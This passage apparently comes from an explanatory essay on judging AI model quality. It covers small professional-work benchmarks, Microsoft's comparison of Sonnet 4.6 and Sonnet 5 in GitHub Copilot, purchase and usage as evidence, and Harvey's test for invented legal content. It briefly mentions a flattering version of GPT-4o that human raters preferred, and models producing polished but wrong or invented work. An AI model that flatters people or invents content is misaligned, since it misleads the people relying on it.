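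Epoch's test is small. If the November edition also had about 11 tasks, scoring 50 points lower on one of them would lower a model's average by 4.5 points. The test also reflects the standards of a single research group, and a law firm might grade the same models quite differently.

Another test of professional work ranks them differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its 206 tasks, but described it as bad at software engineering. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, but not graphic design or journalism. Both results could be right, and a preference for either model would agree with one and contradict the other.

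Even the most realistic tests leave out much of what makes a model useful. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of professional work, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect models to become more useful in practice as scores on these tests improve, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

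### Microsoft's comparison of two Sonnets

A company can also test whether a new model is better for its own purposes. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compares Sonnet 5 with the older Sonnet 4.6 in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Each model attempted 15 tasks five times, for 150 runs in total. Twelve tasks involved designing software systems, and three involved upgrading a project to a newer version of its tools.

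| Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Design: attempted the right task | 75% | 75% |
| Design: followed established conventions | 90% | 78% |
| Design: average cost per run | $0.54 | $0.47 |
| Upgrades: attempted the right task | 60% | 100% |
| Upgrades: configuration correct | 0% | 0% |
| Upgrades: average cost per run | $0.55 | $2.01 |

Microsoft's results are compatible with the early customers' view that Sonnet 5 was more agentic. In one upgrade, the user asked for version 1.22.0 of a toolkit. Sonnet 4.6 installed 1.22.1 all five times because Microsoft's documentation recommended it, while Sonnet 5 installed the requested version every time. Sonnet 5 also investigated further, and in one run it used 69 million tokens, found undocumented steps and met 21 of 30 requirements.

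Customers who praised this persistence might not have noticed how many tokens it used. Sonnet 5 was a third cheaper per token, but it used 12 times as many tokens on a typical design run and 10 times as many on a typical upgrade. Its token use also varied widely, from 16,000 to 6.6 million on the same design task. Its average cost on design tasks was still lower, which is possible only if most of the extra tokens were the cheapest kind, those the system had already stored from earlier steps.

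Microsoft labels the "attempted the right task" rows as task completion, which makes the upgrade results sound much better than they were. Sonnet 5 "completed" every upgrade but never got the configuration right. The difference between Sonnet 4.6's 60% and Sonnet 5's 100% comes almost entirely from one task. Sonnet 4.6 failed six of its 15 upgrade runs, and five of those failures were the version mix-up.

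The comparison has other limits. A language model judged the results. Both Sonnets also ran at their default reasoning levels, as the comparison's author, Waldek Mastykarz, acknowledged when a reader asked, and different settings might have reduced Sonnet 5's token use. The results are most useful to a company that does similar work with the same software. They also show why an average preference rate for an upgrade has limited use for a particular customer, who may do mostly the kind of work that got worse.

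### Usage and purchases

Customers who keep paying for a model after several months have had time to discover its mistakes, and they lose money if they choose badly. Their purchases could therefore be better evidence of value than a rater's choice between two answers. METR's developers who would no longer work without AI provided similar evidence.

However, a customer can sensibly buy the worse model if it is cheaper. Suppose a failed task costs a company $100 to fix. A model that charges $30 per task and succeeds 60% of the time has an expected cost of $70, while one that charges $7 and succeeds 50% of the time has an expected cost of $57. The second is the better purchase even though it fails more often. Real price differences can be far larger. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task on average and DeepSeek V4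 Flash about four cents. Kan and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

Price and quality also tend to change together. Anthropic charged 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, so an increase in use after the launch could come from the better model, the lower price or both.

Access also affects usage. Anthropic once apologised because Fable 5 was unavailable, and a usage chart from that period would have shown a collapse unrelated to quality. By default, customers who use Fable models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may deter some companies. Safeguards also redirect many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to Opus models, so a count of requests to Fable would include some that an Opus model answered.

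Habit and default settings also affect which model people use. Mowshowitz uses Opus 5.5 for most work, as Anthropic advises, partly because he prefers not to think hard about the choice unless a task will run at scale. This is evidence that Opus 5.5 is good enough for that work, but not that he compared it with Fable 5.2 on each task.

A developer could remove some of these confounders by offering a random group of customers both models at the same price, with neither as the default, and recording which one they were using three months later. This would still measure only differences that customers could notice, but they would have much longer to notice them.

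### Where preference helps and where it misleads

Preference is most useful for finding qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric. A rubric can require a presentation to contain the right figures, but it is hard to list every way a slide can look wrong. When AA-Briefcase launched, the two leading models on presentation, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, looked at images of their files an average of 21 and 12 times per task before submitting them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about once in ten tasks. The comparisons seem to have rewarded this sensible habit, which a check of the figures alone could have missed, though the better models may simply have been both more skilled at design and more likely to review their work.

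Human preference has been most misleading when the person choosing couldn't see the fault or when it appeared only later, as with the untested AI research ideas and the flattering version of GPT-4o. The research ideas could be judged by the finished projects, and GPT-4o could have been tested for flattery.

AA-Briefcase combines the two kinds of measurement partly because models can produce polished work that is wrong. Fable 5 had the highest rubric score at launch but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. A combined rating can still hide this problem, since good presentation can make up for missed requirements. Publishing the rubric score next to the rating, as Anthropic did, lets readers compare the two.

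The legal software company Harvey used preferences more productively. It asked legal experts to choose between pairs of thorough answers and found that invented content was one of the main reasons for their choices. Harvey and Artificial Analysis then built a test for it. One language model lists statements in a legal document that the case files seem to contradict or don't support, and a second model tries to rebut each objection. If a serious objection remains, the document scores zero, however many other requirements it meets. The test doesn't check citations of statutes or past cases, so it can miss an invented precedent. But it applies the experts' standard to every document, including those in which a busy reader would overlook the invention.
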